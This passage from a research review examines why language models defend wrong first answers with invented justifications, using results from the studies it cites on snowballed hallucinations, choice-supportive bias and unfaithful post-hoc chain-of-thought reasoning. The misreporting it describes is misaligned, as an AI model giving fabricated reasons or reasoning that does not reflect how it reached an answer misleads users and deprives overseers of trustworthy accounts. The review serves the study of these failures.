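The more recent *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models can do in one step, using a problem where the theory makes a stronger prediction. The model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, and has to say which single one has the same effect as the whole list. Under a standard conjecture, once the list is long enough, a model that answers in one step will do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

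Small transformers trained on this problem without written intermediate steps could track about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. This fits the theory well, since there was a limit at each depth and it rose with the number of layers.

Large general-purpose models did much worse. He and colleagues put the same problem into words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to open reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. The largest, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 62% of the four-rotation problems when it could reason. When they replaced the reasoning with filler text, no model scored above 3%. A four-layer network can learn to follow 30 rearrangements, so a lack of layers can't explain why a far larger model failed at four rotations. More likely, its training never taught it to do this task in one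 step.

The models did better on some ordinary mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the four open models that He and colleagues tested solved between 13% and 33% with their reasoning erased, and the largest did best. On AIME, a harder American contest, Qwen3-32B solved almost nothing without its reasoning. These figures may understate what models can do in one step, because models trained to reason at length may be unusually bad at answering without doing so.

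*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) avoids that problem by testing models that are meant to answer in one step, including Jev, which produces probabilities for the possible answers instead of writing text. The study used a separate reasoning model to sort questions by how much reasoning they needed. On questions that needed reasoning, open models with 27 billion parameters were right 62% to 70% of the time, and those with 4 or 9 billion were right 53% to 60%. Every model did at least 21 percentage points better on questions that could be answered in one step. Starting from a model trained to reason made no real difference on these everyday tasks, presumably because it could not write anything down.

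The limit also depends on details that seem trivial. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured the longest sequence that each of 205 models could count exactly more than half the time. Changing the symbol to be counted, or the separator between symbols, could change a model's limit severalfold. In six open models, they could still read the right count from the early layers after the model had begun to give wrong answers. A model that answers wrongly in one step has therefore sometimes computed the right answer but failed to output it.

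Comparisons between such studies need care. Many of them try to prevent reasoning by limiting the reply to a few tokens, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that a reply of several tokens still takes several steps. An opening "Yes" or "No" is a stricter test because the model gives its answer in the first token.

None of these studies used Zhang and colleagues' questions. The leading closed models of late 2026 are probably better at answering in one step than the open models in these experiments, so a route of two flights may no longer be hard enough to make them fail. The most useful change would be to lengthen the routes, since adding cities alone would leave every route at two flights. The required length is hard to predict. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on the rearrangement problem, each doubling of the problem's length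 required about 4.8 more layers, but the Qwen3 results suggest that general-purpose models fall far short of what their depth allows. Researchers would have to lengthen the routes until the model they were testing did no better than chance on a mix of questions where a route exists and questions where it doesn't.

Flight questions suit this approach because checking a single flight against the list stays easy however long the route is. Primality questions are less suitable because checking a proposed factor gets harder as the numbers grow. A ten-digit number has 9,592 possible prime factors to rule out instead of 34, which should be too many for any model to rule out in one step. But a model might also fail the recognition test on numbers that large, and its false factorization would then count as an ordinary error.

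## How often it happens: the measured rates and what they show

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on their questions. They ran the two OpenAI models in April and May 2023 and again in March 2024. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the rates describe early chat models, not current ones.

For the main results, the researchers asked each question once, with greedy decoding and no worked examples in the prompt. Every wrong answer came with a justification, which gave them a claim to test. They picked out the false flights by hand. For primes and senators, they gave GPT-3.5 the reply and asked it to list the factors or name the senator. They checked 30 of these extractions for each set and found no mistakes. In the recognition test, they asked about each factor separately. For each senator, they asked whether he had represented the state and whether he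 had attended the college.

| Model and question set | Wrong answers (of 500) | Error rate | Own claims rejected | Recognition rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, flights | 410 | 82.0% | 396 | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5, primes | 339 | 67.8% | 125 | 36.9% |
| GPT-3.5, senators | 153 | 30.6% | 98 | 64.1% |
| GPT-4, flights | 442 | 88.4% | 417 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4, primes | 374 | 74.8% | 346 | 92.5% |
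| GPT-4, senators | 435 | 87.0% | 323 | 74.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, flights | 487 | 97.4% | 474 | 97.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, primes | 248 | 49.6% | 215 | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, senators | 265 | 53.0% | 257 | 97.0% |

Averaged over the three sets, the error rates were 60.13% for GPT-3.5, 83.40% for GPT-4 and 66.67% for Llama 2. The published average recognition rates were 67.37%, 87.03% and 93.67%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-3.5's recognition rate on the senator set as 68.6%, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%, so either the count or the percentage is a misprint. Using 64.1% would lower GPT-3.5's average to 65.8%.

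GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on every set. Zhang and colleagues remarked on this in 2023 because most people considered GPT-4 the better model. GPT-3.5's own results also differed widely between sets, which is not visible in the averages. It rejected nearly all of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factorisations. It did not recognise the other 63% as false, so those were ordinary errors rather than snowballed ones.

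### Why one rate is not enough

The recognition rate covers only the questions that a model gets wrong, so it can stay high when wrong answers become rare. The overall snowball rate covers all the questions:

*overall snowball rate* = *error rate* × *recognition rate*

When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 1,251 of the 1,500 questions wrong and rejected its own claim in 1,086 of those cases, for an overall snowball rate of 72.4%. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, it got 58 questions wrong and rejected its own claim in 55 cases, for an overall rate of 3.7%. The number of snowballed hallucinations fell by about 95%, while the share of wrong answers in which GPT-4 rejected its own claim rose slightly, from 87% to 95%.

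In the 2023 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that with step-by-step prompting, snowballed hallucinations still occurred in 95% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly. This is accurate for GPT-4, but a reader could easily conclude that the prompt had failed. In the 2024 version, they point out that the absolute number of snowballed hallucinations fell substantially.

The table below adds up the published counts for the three sets in each experiment. Its recognition rates weight every wrong answer equally, so they differ a little from the published averages, which weight every set equally.

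| Experiment | Model | Wrong answers (of 1,500) | Snowballed hallucinations | Recognition rate | Overall snowball rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | GPT-3.5 | 902 | 619 | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| Direct question | GPT-4 | 1,251 | 1,086 | 86.8% | 72.4% |
| Direct question | Llama 2 70B | 1,000 | 946 | 94.6% | 63.1% |
| Step by step | GPT-3.5 | 141 | 123 | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Step by step | GPT-4 | 58 | 55 | 94.8% | 3.7% |
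| Step by step | Llama 2 70B | 1,003 | 937 | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Step by step, composite sets | GPT-3.5 | 903 | 691 | 76.5% | 46.1% |
| Step by step, composite sets | GPT-4 | 853 | 656 | 76.9% | 43.7% |
| Direct question, March 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 1,329 or 1,429 | 1,297 | 97.6% or 90.8% | 86.5% |
| Direct question, March 2024 | GPT-4 | 1,138 | 1,071 | 94.1% | 71.4% |

The difference in weighting matters most for GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompting. Its published average recognition rate, 44.25%, looks like a sharp fall because it gives two errors about primes the same weight as 139 errors about flights. GPT-3.5 recognized 0% of the prime errors and 88.5% of the flight errors, and it made no errors about senators. Weighting every error equally gives 87.2%.

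Step-by-step prompting did not help Llama 2 overall. It made 1,003 errors with the prompt and 1,000 without it. Its errors fell from 487 to 436 on flights and from 265 to 200 on senators, but rose from 248 to 367 on primes. So the prompt did not improve every chat model of the time as much as it improved the two GPT models.

### Three problems at once

Most of the errors returned on the composite sets, where each question combines three problems. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 40.0% of the flight questions, 70.4% of the prime questions and 60.2% of the senator questions wrong. GPT-3.5's error rates, in the same order, were 98.2%, 42.8% and 39.6%.

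Some increase was inevitable, because a question with three parts gives a model three chances to make a mistake. If a model gets a single problem wrong with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it will get at least one of three wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. GPT-4's error rates on single problems were 4.2% for flights, 7.4% for primes and zero for senators, so this formula predicts about 12%, 21% and zero. For GPT-3.5 it predicts 62%, 1% and zero. The actual rates were far higher in every case, which means combining the problems made each one harder for the models.

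The early commitments that Zhang and colleagues saw in the replies are a plausible cause of the high error rates. But the rates for the prime and senator questions may also be somewhat too high, because the intended answers to some of those questions may be wrong. The flight questions don't have that problem, and GPT-4's error rate on them was still more than three times what the formula predicts.

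### Random draws, beam search and the 2024 rerun

Sampling tokens at random made little difference to the GPT models' snowball rates. GPT-4's overall rate was 72.4% under greedy decoding, 70.3% at a temperature of 0.6 and 69.9% at 0.9. GPT-3.5's rate was about 41% in all three settings.

These results also indicate how confident the models were. When a model samples its answers at random, its error rate estimates the average probability it gives to a wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4 got 437 of the 500 flight questions and 377 of the 500 prime questions wrong, so that average was about 87% on flights and 75% on primes. If the right and wrong first words had usually been about equally likely, the error rates would have been much nearer to 50%.

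The researchers could try beam search only on Llama 2, because OpenAI did not offer it for its models. The search kept ten partial texts at a time. Errors about primes fell from 248 to 176, but errors about senators rose from 265 to 365.

The paper reports that the average error rate didn't change with beam search, but its flight figures conflict. One table gives 459 wrong answers about flights, while another gives 487 snowballed hallucinations out of 495 wrong answers. A model can't reject 487 of its false claims if it gave only 459 wrong answers. Using 495 would raise the average error rate from 66.7% to 69.1%. The same conflicting figures appear for Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.6, so one row may have been copied by mistake. Neither count shows any sign that beam search helped overall.

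In the March 2024 rerun, GPT-4's overall snowball rate was 71.4%, almost the same as before. Its error counts on the individual sets changed much more, falling from 442 to 381 on flights and from 435 to 263 on senators, but rising from 374 to 494 on primes. GPT-3.5 got worse on all three sets, and its recognition rate on primes rose from 36.9% to 99.4%.

GPT-3.5's senator figures in the rerun also conflict. The table of errors lists 371 wrong answers, while the table of recognition lists 363 rejected claims out of 471. Each table's average is consistent with its own number, so we can't tell from the averages which is right. The model's recognition rate was 97.8% if it made 371 errors and 77.1% if it made 471. Either way, the overall snowball rate for senators is 72.6%, because it is the 363 rejected claims divided by the 500 questions.

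### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

The prime questions became the subject of a public argument in the summer of 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. One task was to say whether a number was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy on it fell sharply between the two versions. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

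Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score well or badly just by always giving the same answer. They gave the same models 500 non-prime numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not get the answer from the last digit or another simple shortcut.

On this wider test, the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number not prime. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task and that each mostly guessed the same answer. They found no evidence that the models' capability had changed along with their behaviour.

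Chen and colleagues then revised their test to use 500 primes from Zhang and colleagues' set and 500 non-primes from the same range. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers not prime (the paper prints 99.7%, but its two components, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%). Based on the published percentages, it classified 499 of the 500 non-primes correctly but only 12 of the 500 primes. Chen and colleagues' findings on the June version agree with Narayanan and Kapoor's.

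They disagree about the March version, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonably good at identifying both primes and non-primes. The choice of non-primes may explain this. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called these numbers not prime and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the non-primes right, for a total of 84%, which matches GPT-4's score.

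The match could be a coincidence, but the published transcripts fit the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly answered that 16450 and 9175 are not prime. It called 4323 prime after claiming that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder, but 3 × 1441 = 4323. Such a shortcut could not have worked on Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers.

Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 did any real checking in its written working. In one transcript, the March version lists every prime up to the square root of 19997, states that none of them divides 19997, and concludes that the number is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it never carried out the divisions. In other runs, which Chen and colleagues published in an appendix, GPT-4 wrote out each quotient, with occasional arithmetic mistakes.

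### What the dispute means for snowballing

Zhang and colleagues' prime set has the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor identified, and the recognition test makes it worse. The right answer is "Yes" to every original question and "No" to every question about a proposed factor. A model that always said "No" would fail all 500 prime questions and pass all 500 recognition tests. Its overall snowball rate would be 100%, even if it knew nothing about arithmetic. It would still contradict itself by writing a false factorisation and later denying it, but the denial would not be evidence that it knew the factorisation was false.

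GPT-4 came very close to this pattern in March 2024, with an error rate of 98.8% and a recognition rate of 96.8% on primes. GPT-3.5's rates were 94.6% and 99.4%. These are the highest combined figures on any set in the rerun, but they are poor evidence of unused knowledge. GPT-3.5 did not fit the pattern in 2023, because it accepted most of its own false factors. GPT-4's results from that year, 74.8% and 92.5%, fall in between. Without questions about non-primes and true factors, we can't tell how much of its success came from checking and how much from a habit of saying "No".

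The benefit of step-by-step prompting on primes is uncertain for the same reason. GPT-4's errors fell from 374 to 37 and GPT-3.5's from 339 to 2, but because every number in the set is prime, a model could achieve this by listing some possible factors and asserting that none of them works. On the mixed set, Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised the March GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. This is some evidence of a real gain, although the last-digit shortcut would be enough to reach the higher figure.

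The June version gained nothing from the same request to think step by step because it didn't do so. Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638 in March. GPT-3.5's March version often wrote "No" first and then reasoned, sometimes to the correct conclusion that the number was prime. Asking a model to think step by step therefore doesn't guarantee that it will reason before it answers.

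The flight and senator results are much stronger evidence than the prime results. On those sets the wrong answer is "Yes", but the model has to answer "No" to reject its own claim, so a model that always gave the same answer would never do both. GPT-4 answered "Yes" and later rejected its supporting claim on 740 of these 1,000 questions, Llama 2 on 731 and GPT-3.5 on 494. In March 2024 the figures were 593 for GPT-4 and 827 for GPT-3.5. The rate of snowballed hallucination is therefore high even without the primes, and a habit of favouring one word can't explain it.

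A more complicated habit could explain the results, such as a tendency to say "Yes" when asked whether any route exists and "No" when asked about a particular flight. Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so their results can't rule this out.

The senator test is also easy to pass by chance, because the model can reject its claim by answering "No" to either of two questions. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would reject 75% of its claims, about the same as GPT-4's 74.3%. GPT-4 was probably not guessing, since it correctly named Bowdoin when asked about John P. Hale, but the rate alone doesn't show that it did better than chance.

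The flight results are the strongest of the three. In the main experiment, all three models rejected at least 94% of their own false flights, and the list that showed these flights to be false was in the context both when the models claimed them and when they checked them.

### Later runs of the questions

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) ran all three question sets on 14 models from 2023 and 2024 as part of a larger test of hallucination. They told the models to answer yes or no first and then give the factors, senator or flights, so every model had to commit to an answer before explaining it. Their hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. On the three sets combined, GPT-3.5 scored 0.83, GPT-4 0.86, Llama 2 70B 0.84 and Llama 3 70B 0.87.

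This confirms that newer models of the period still got most of these questions wrong when they had to answer at once. It doesn't measure snowballing, because Ravichander and colleagues did not include a recognition test. Their ranking also shows the effect of using sets in which every question has the same right answer. RedPajama 3B, a small model that did badly on most of the other tasks, got the best score, 0.39. Its guesses probably just happened to match the right answers more often, since it is unlikely to have been better than GPT-4 at finding factors or routes.

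The researchers also looked for the source of the senator errors. They searched a large public collection of web text, which they considered a likely source of the Llama models' training data, and found that it commonly contained the correct information about where the senators had studied. This is mild evidence against the simplest form of the knowledge-gap explanation, although a model can't necessarily recall every fact in its training data.

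No one appears to have published results for the three question sets on models released in 2025 or 2026, with or without the recognition test. *SCE* (2025), a study of making model output more reliable, reuses the prime and senator questions but pairs them with wrong answers that the researchers wrote themselves. The software tool garak, which scans models for weaknesses, includes prime and senator questions but leaves them switched off by default. Researchers have since mostly studied other forms of the problem. The follow-up studies that *PHRBench* (2026) reviews are about how hallucinations affect later reasoning, conversations and groups of agents.

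*BeyondBench* (2025) has the closest recent figures on primes, from tasks about sequences of prime numbers. GPT-5 got 96% of them right and o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, got 98%. GPT-5 wrote an average of 540 tokens per task and o3-mini wrote 2,091, so both could work through the problem at length before answering. A reasoning model from late 2026 would probably get nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' original questions right, which would leave few wrong answers to test for snowballing. No one has yet measured how often a current model would snowball if it had to begin with "Yes" or "No".

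## Why a model defends its first answer

Zhang and colleagues explain snowballing as a side effect of learning to continue text. Applied to 9677, their explanation runs as follows:

1. A language model writes whatever is likely to come next, given the context.
2. In ordinary text, a statement that a number is not prime usually comes with a reason, and the usual reason is a factorisation.
3. 9677 has no factorisation to give.
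4. Published text rarely shows an author taking back what they have just written.
5. After "No", a false factorisation is therefore the likeliest continuation.

The first premise is close to a description of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues write in the 2023 version of their paper that models learn to produce text consistent with their context. Instruction tuning then changes which continuations are likely, so developers could in principle train a model to retract its answers more often. The second premise fits the results, since every wrong answer came with a justification, and the third is arithmetic.

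The fourth premise is the least certain. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues point out that a person may make and fix several mistakes while drafting an answer, but the finished text leaves them out. Finished text would therefore give a model few examples of a writer retracting a claim. This is a hypothesis, and they did not count retractions in any training data. Forums and interview transcripts contain some, but the argument only requires retractions to be much rarer than explanations, which seems a safe assumption. Zhang and colleagues also mention exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and then generating from the model's own output.

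The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a model could stay consistent with "No" by saying only that the number has divisors other than 1 and itself. GPT-4 usually named factors, perhaps because specific reasons are more common in its training text or because human raters preferred them.

The model is also unlikely to have seen 13 × 745 = 9677 in training. It has learned the form of such a reason and has to fill in the numbers. At each step the network's probabilities must add up to 100%, so some number becomes likely enough to appear in the answer, even when no number would be right.

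### A toy calculation

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a model is asked whether 9677 is prime, and has a 55% chance of starting its answer with "No" and a 45% chance of starting with "Yes". After "No", it gives a factorisation 95% of the time, a vague reason 4% and a retraction 1%.

| Continuation | Chance before the first word | Chance after "No" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No" and a false factorisation | 52.25% | 95% |
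| "No" and a vague reason | 2.2% | 4% |
| "No" and a retraction | 0.55% | 1% |
| "Yes" | 45% | 0% |

Writing "No" raises the chance of a false factorisation from about 52% to 95%, although the model has learned nothing new about 9677. With greedy decoding, the model would write "No" and a false factorisation every time, so its output would not show the 45% chance of "Yes".

The same toy model can also pass the recognition test without any change in its probabilities. If 9677 were not prime, at least one of the 25 primes up to 97 would divide it. Suppose, for simplicity, that at most one could, and that the model splits its 55% probability that 9677 is not prime by giving 7% to 13 and 2% to each of the other 24. In a new session, it will answer that 13 is not a factor, because it gives 13 only a 7% chance of being one, and it will reject the other primes for the same reason.

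Once "No" is in the context, though, the model has to name a factor. With the 45% for "prime" excluded, the share for 13 rises to 7/55, or about 13%. Greedy decoding picks 13 because each of the other candidates gets only about 4%.

These probabilities are consistent, just as a person can expect a lottery to have a winner while expecting any given ticket to lose. So a model could write a false factor and later reject it without ever having known that it was false. This could explain much of the results on the prime-number questions. GPT-4's average probability for the wrong answer on that set was about 75%, which would be only 3% per factor if divided equally among 25 possible prime factors.

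This explanation fits the flight example less well. The list in the context settles whether each flight exists, so a model that used it properly would give any flight not on the list a probability near zero. GPT-4 wrote one anyway, and the most likely cause is the "Yes" at the start of its answer.

In one example from *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024), Claude was asked whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. It was wrong when the prompt told it to answer first and right when the prompt told it to reason first. The wrong replies that prompted the study had all opened with the answer. The reasoning that followed could easily have exposed the mistake, but the model wrote reasoning that fitted the wrong answer.

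### What happens when a model sees its own answer

The toy calculation assumes that an answer in the context affects what comes next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London measured the effect on a model's confidence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions with two options each, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They recorded the model's answer and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two answer tokens, rather than asking how sure it was.

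In a second turn, Gemma had to give a final answer. Half the time it could see its first answer, and half the time the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Gemma's only record of its first answer was in the context, so the replacement removed it completely. This would be impossible with people, because they remember what they chose.

The second prompt also included advice said to come from another language model. The researchers invented this adviser and set its advice to agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it, or be blank. They also varied the adviser's stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. In all, there were 36 versions of every question.

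Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the first answer was shown, Gemma changed it only after the adviser disagreed, and never when the advice was blank. When the first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, Gemma changed its answer about 12% of the time, judging from the published averages. These changes occurred because the researchers sampled answers at random and worded the second prompt differently.

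Showing Gemma the first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new information about the city. Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly when it was shown neither the answer nor any advice, but was far too high when the answer was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it. They also found the bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview, then tested three possible explanations.

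To check whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it saw without using the question, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right on its own, and showed it the wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real, correct answer, so it was not just copying. But it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Some of those cases may be due to the advice, since the figure averages over all three kinds of advice.

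Text in the context might also outweigh facts the model has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed its first answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The flight questions also had all the facts in the context.

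Finally, when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency. The result does rule out a crude version of the text-continuation theory, in which a model agrees with any statement in its context. But a subtler version predicts the same result, because in most written dialogue speakers stick to an answer they have just given, while other speakers are free to disagree. A model that had learned this pattern would treat its own answer differently from someone else's even if it had no drive for self-consistency.

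The experiment also did not test for snowballing, because Gemma only had to choose an option again, not justify it. The results show how a visible answer affects the model's choice, but not whether it leads to new false claims.

### Stubborn alone, pliable when contradicted

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was shown.

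Kumaran and colleagues compared these changes with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

That is a fall of 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the formula prescribes after disagreement, but only about 1.1 times as far after agreement. In this example, a fall 2.58 times as large would take the model from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers.

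When Gemma could see its answer, disagreement still had twice the effect it should have had, but the boost of 0.21 partly offset this. The same example then gives roughly 80 + 21 − 34 = 67%, so the model would keep its answer. Adding averages is only approximate, but it shows how a model can be too confident because it sees its own answer and still lose too much confidence when contradicted. If nobody objects, only the first effect operates, as when GPT-4 answered "No" and then explained why 9677 was not prime.

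When Gemma could not see its first answer, it more than half the time followed a disagreeing adviser with only 50% accuracy, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. On a two-option question, such an adviser is no better than a coin toss. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that tuning on human preferences may have made models too deferential, although they did not test this. A general tendency to please would not fully explain the results, because Gemma gave hardly any extra weight to advice that agreed with it.

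Newer models can be just as easy to talk out of an answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The prompt presented the reasoning as support for another choice, without mentioning that anyone disagreed. With reasoning modes off, seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

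The researchers then added a note telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. This raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 points for the small Qwen3.5-4B. As in the Gemma experiment, a model gave more weight to text it was told it had written, but here that counted against the answer it had just given. The note may also have served as evidence, since a model that once reached a different conclusion has some reason to doubt its current one.

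A model sometimes favours a later answer over its first. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) compared the answers that the open model Qwen3-8B favoured partway through its reasoning with those it gave at the end. When the two differed, they asked the model to choose between them without saying which came first. It chose the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that one in 6.7% of cases on one test and never on another. So the model seems to favour the answer with more reasoning behind it. When a reply opens with "No", the first answer usually has more reasoning behind it, because everything that follows is written to support it.

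### Reasons that come after the answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after its conclusion is established. An explanation that follows an opening "No" is an obvious example. Reasoning that appears before the answer can also be post-hoc, if the model was going to give that answer anyway. To test for this, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If adding more sentences no longer changes the answer, those sentences probably don't determine it.

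Shen and Yao looked for a similar effect by asking two models to answer questions directly, then again with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, full reasoning produced the same wrong answer 26% to 62% of the time across three tests. These repeated errors are limited evidence of post-hoc reasoning, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will often make the same mistake twice, and two wrong answers will often match by chance when there are only a few options.

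Looking inside a model can give better evidence. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4, worked out by hand. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly, but its written working gave the value as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and the multiplication by 5 that came next. Haiku moved away from 0.8 when they suppressed the parts of the network that represented either number, and its working changed to match when they changed the user's answer.

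On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku did the calculation and ignored wrong suggestions. It worked backwards only when it could not work forwards. A model that has to explain a guess about a four-digit number also cannot work forwards. The main difference is that Haiku's target came from the user, not from its own earlier answer. The example was also artificial, and the researchers could not explain why Haiku used the suggestion.

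Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of post-hoc reasoning without planting any answer. They put 4,834 pairs of opposite questions to 15 leading models and one untuned model, asking each question separately and telling the model to reason first. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" to the first question 198 times out of 200, in one reply reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It wrongly answered "No" to the second 126 times out of 200, in one reply arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

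In other pairs, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates depending on the question. The researchers counted a pair only if the model was much less accurate on one version and the errors matched its general tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to that kind of question. GPT-4o-mini met both criteria in 13.5% of pairs, compared with 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two of 4,834 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

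The untuned Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 3.25%, compared with 2.09% for the tuned Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is rough because the models are different versions, but it suggests that models can learn this habit from ordinary text during pretraining, rather than only from tuning.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that the lean towards "Yes" or "No" was partly detectable in the models' internal activity before any reasoning began. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that changing the wording of a question could change which facts a model recalls, and those facts could then lead it to a different answer. In that case the reasoning would be inconsistent but not post-hoc.

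Some models have also used an illogical step to reach the right answer to a hard mathematics problem, then called the same step illogical when asked about it separately. The final answers were correct, so these are not snowballed hallucinations, but the models still wrote something that they rejected when they only had to judge it.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal activity, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite decision. This changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

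This is the most direct evidence that a decision can shape the reasons for it, although changing a model's internal activity may also have affected the reasoning directly. The method doesn't always work. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some success in predicting a reasoning model's final answer from its internal activity, but little success in changing that answer. In the other models it studied, the activity seemed to represent general ideas, such as whether something was plausible, rather than a stored answer. Researchers can therefore sometimes predict an answer that the model hasn't yet settled on.

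### Whether "rationalising" implies a motive

People who rationalise usually have a motive for protecting their conclusion, such as pride or embarrassment. The experiments with Haiku and with tool calls show that a model's stated reasons can depend on its answer, but they don't show that the model has anything to gain from defending that answer. The text-continuation theory doesn't require such a motive.

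*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* suggests a practical reason for a model to defend its first answer. If the model is already confident, working everything out again is mostly wasted effort. If it then makes a mistake in its working, it may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake to a wrong conclusion. This strategy works well when the initial confidence is justified, but it fails on a question like the one about 9677, where the first answer was little better than a guess.

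Gemma often abandoned its answers for advice no more accurate than a coin toss, which is also hard to reconcile with a motive to protect them. The clearest sign of such a motive would be a model choosing its false reasons to avoid detection. GPT-4 did not do this with 9677, since it gave a factorisation that is easy to refute.

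## What makes a model take back a wrong answer

A wrong answer snowballs when the model commits to it too early, the answer in the context shapes what it writes next, and the model doesn't retract it. A remedy can prevent any of these three steps. Step-by-step prompting prevents the first by delaying the answer, and it removed about 95% of GPT-4's snowballed hallucinations on the original questions. But it can't help once a wrong answer is in the context.

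### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how often models correct an error that is already in the conversation. In one version of the test, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model has to continue a reply that Tsui began with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the same wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ended its reply without correcting the error in the first version, but explained in the second that the answer is 2.

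Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

*blind spot* = 1 − (*accuracy with the error in the model's reply*) / (*accuracy with the error in the user's message*)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was 1.9% when the error was in its own reply and 65.2% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, or 97.1%. A model that corrected errors in both places equally often would have a blind spot of zero.

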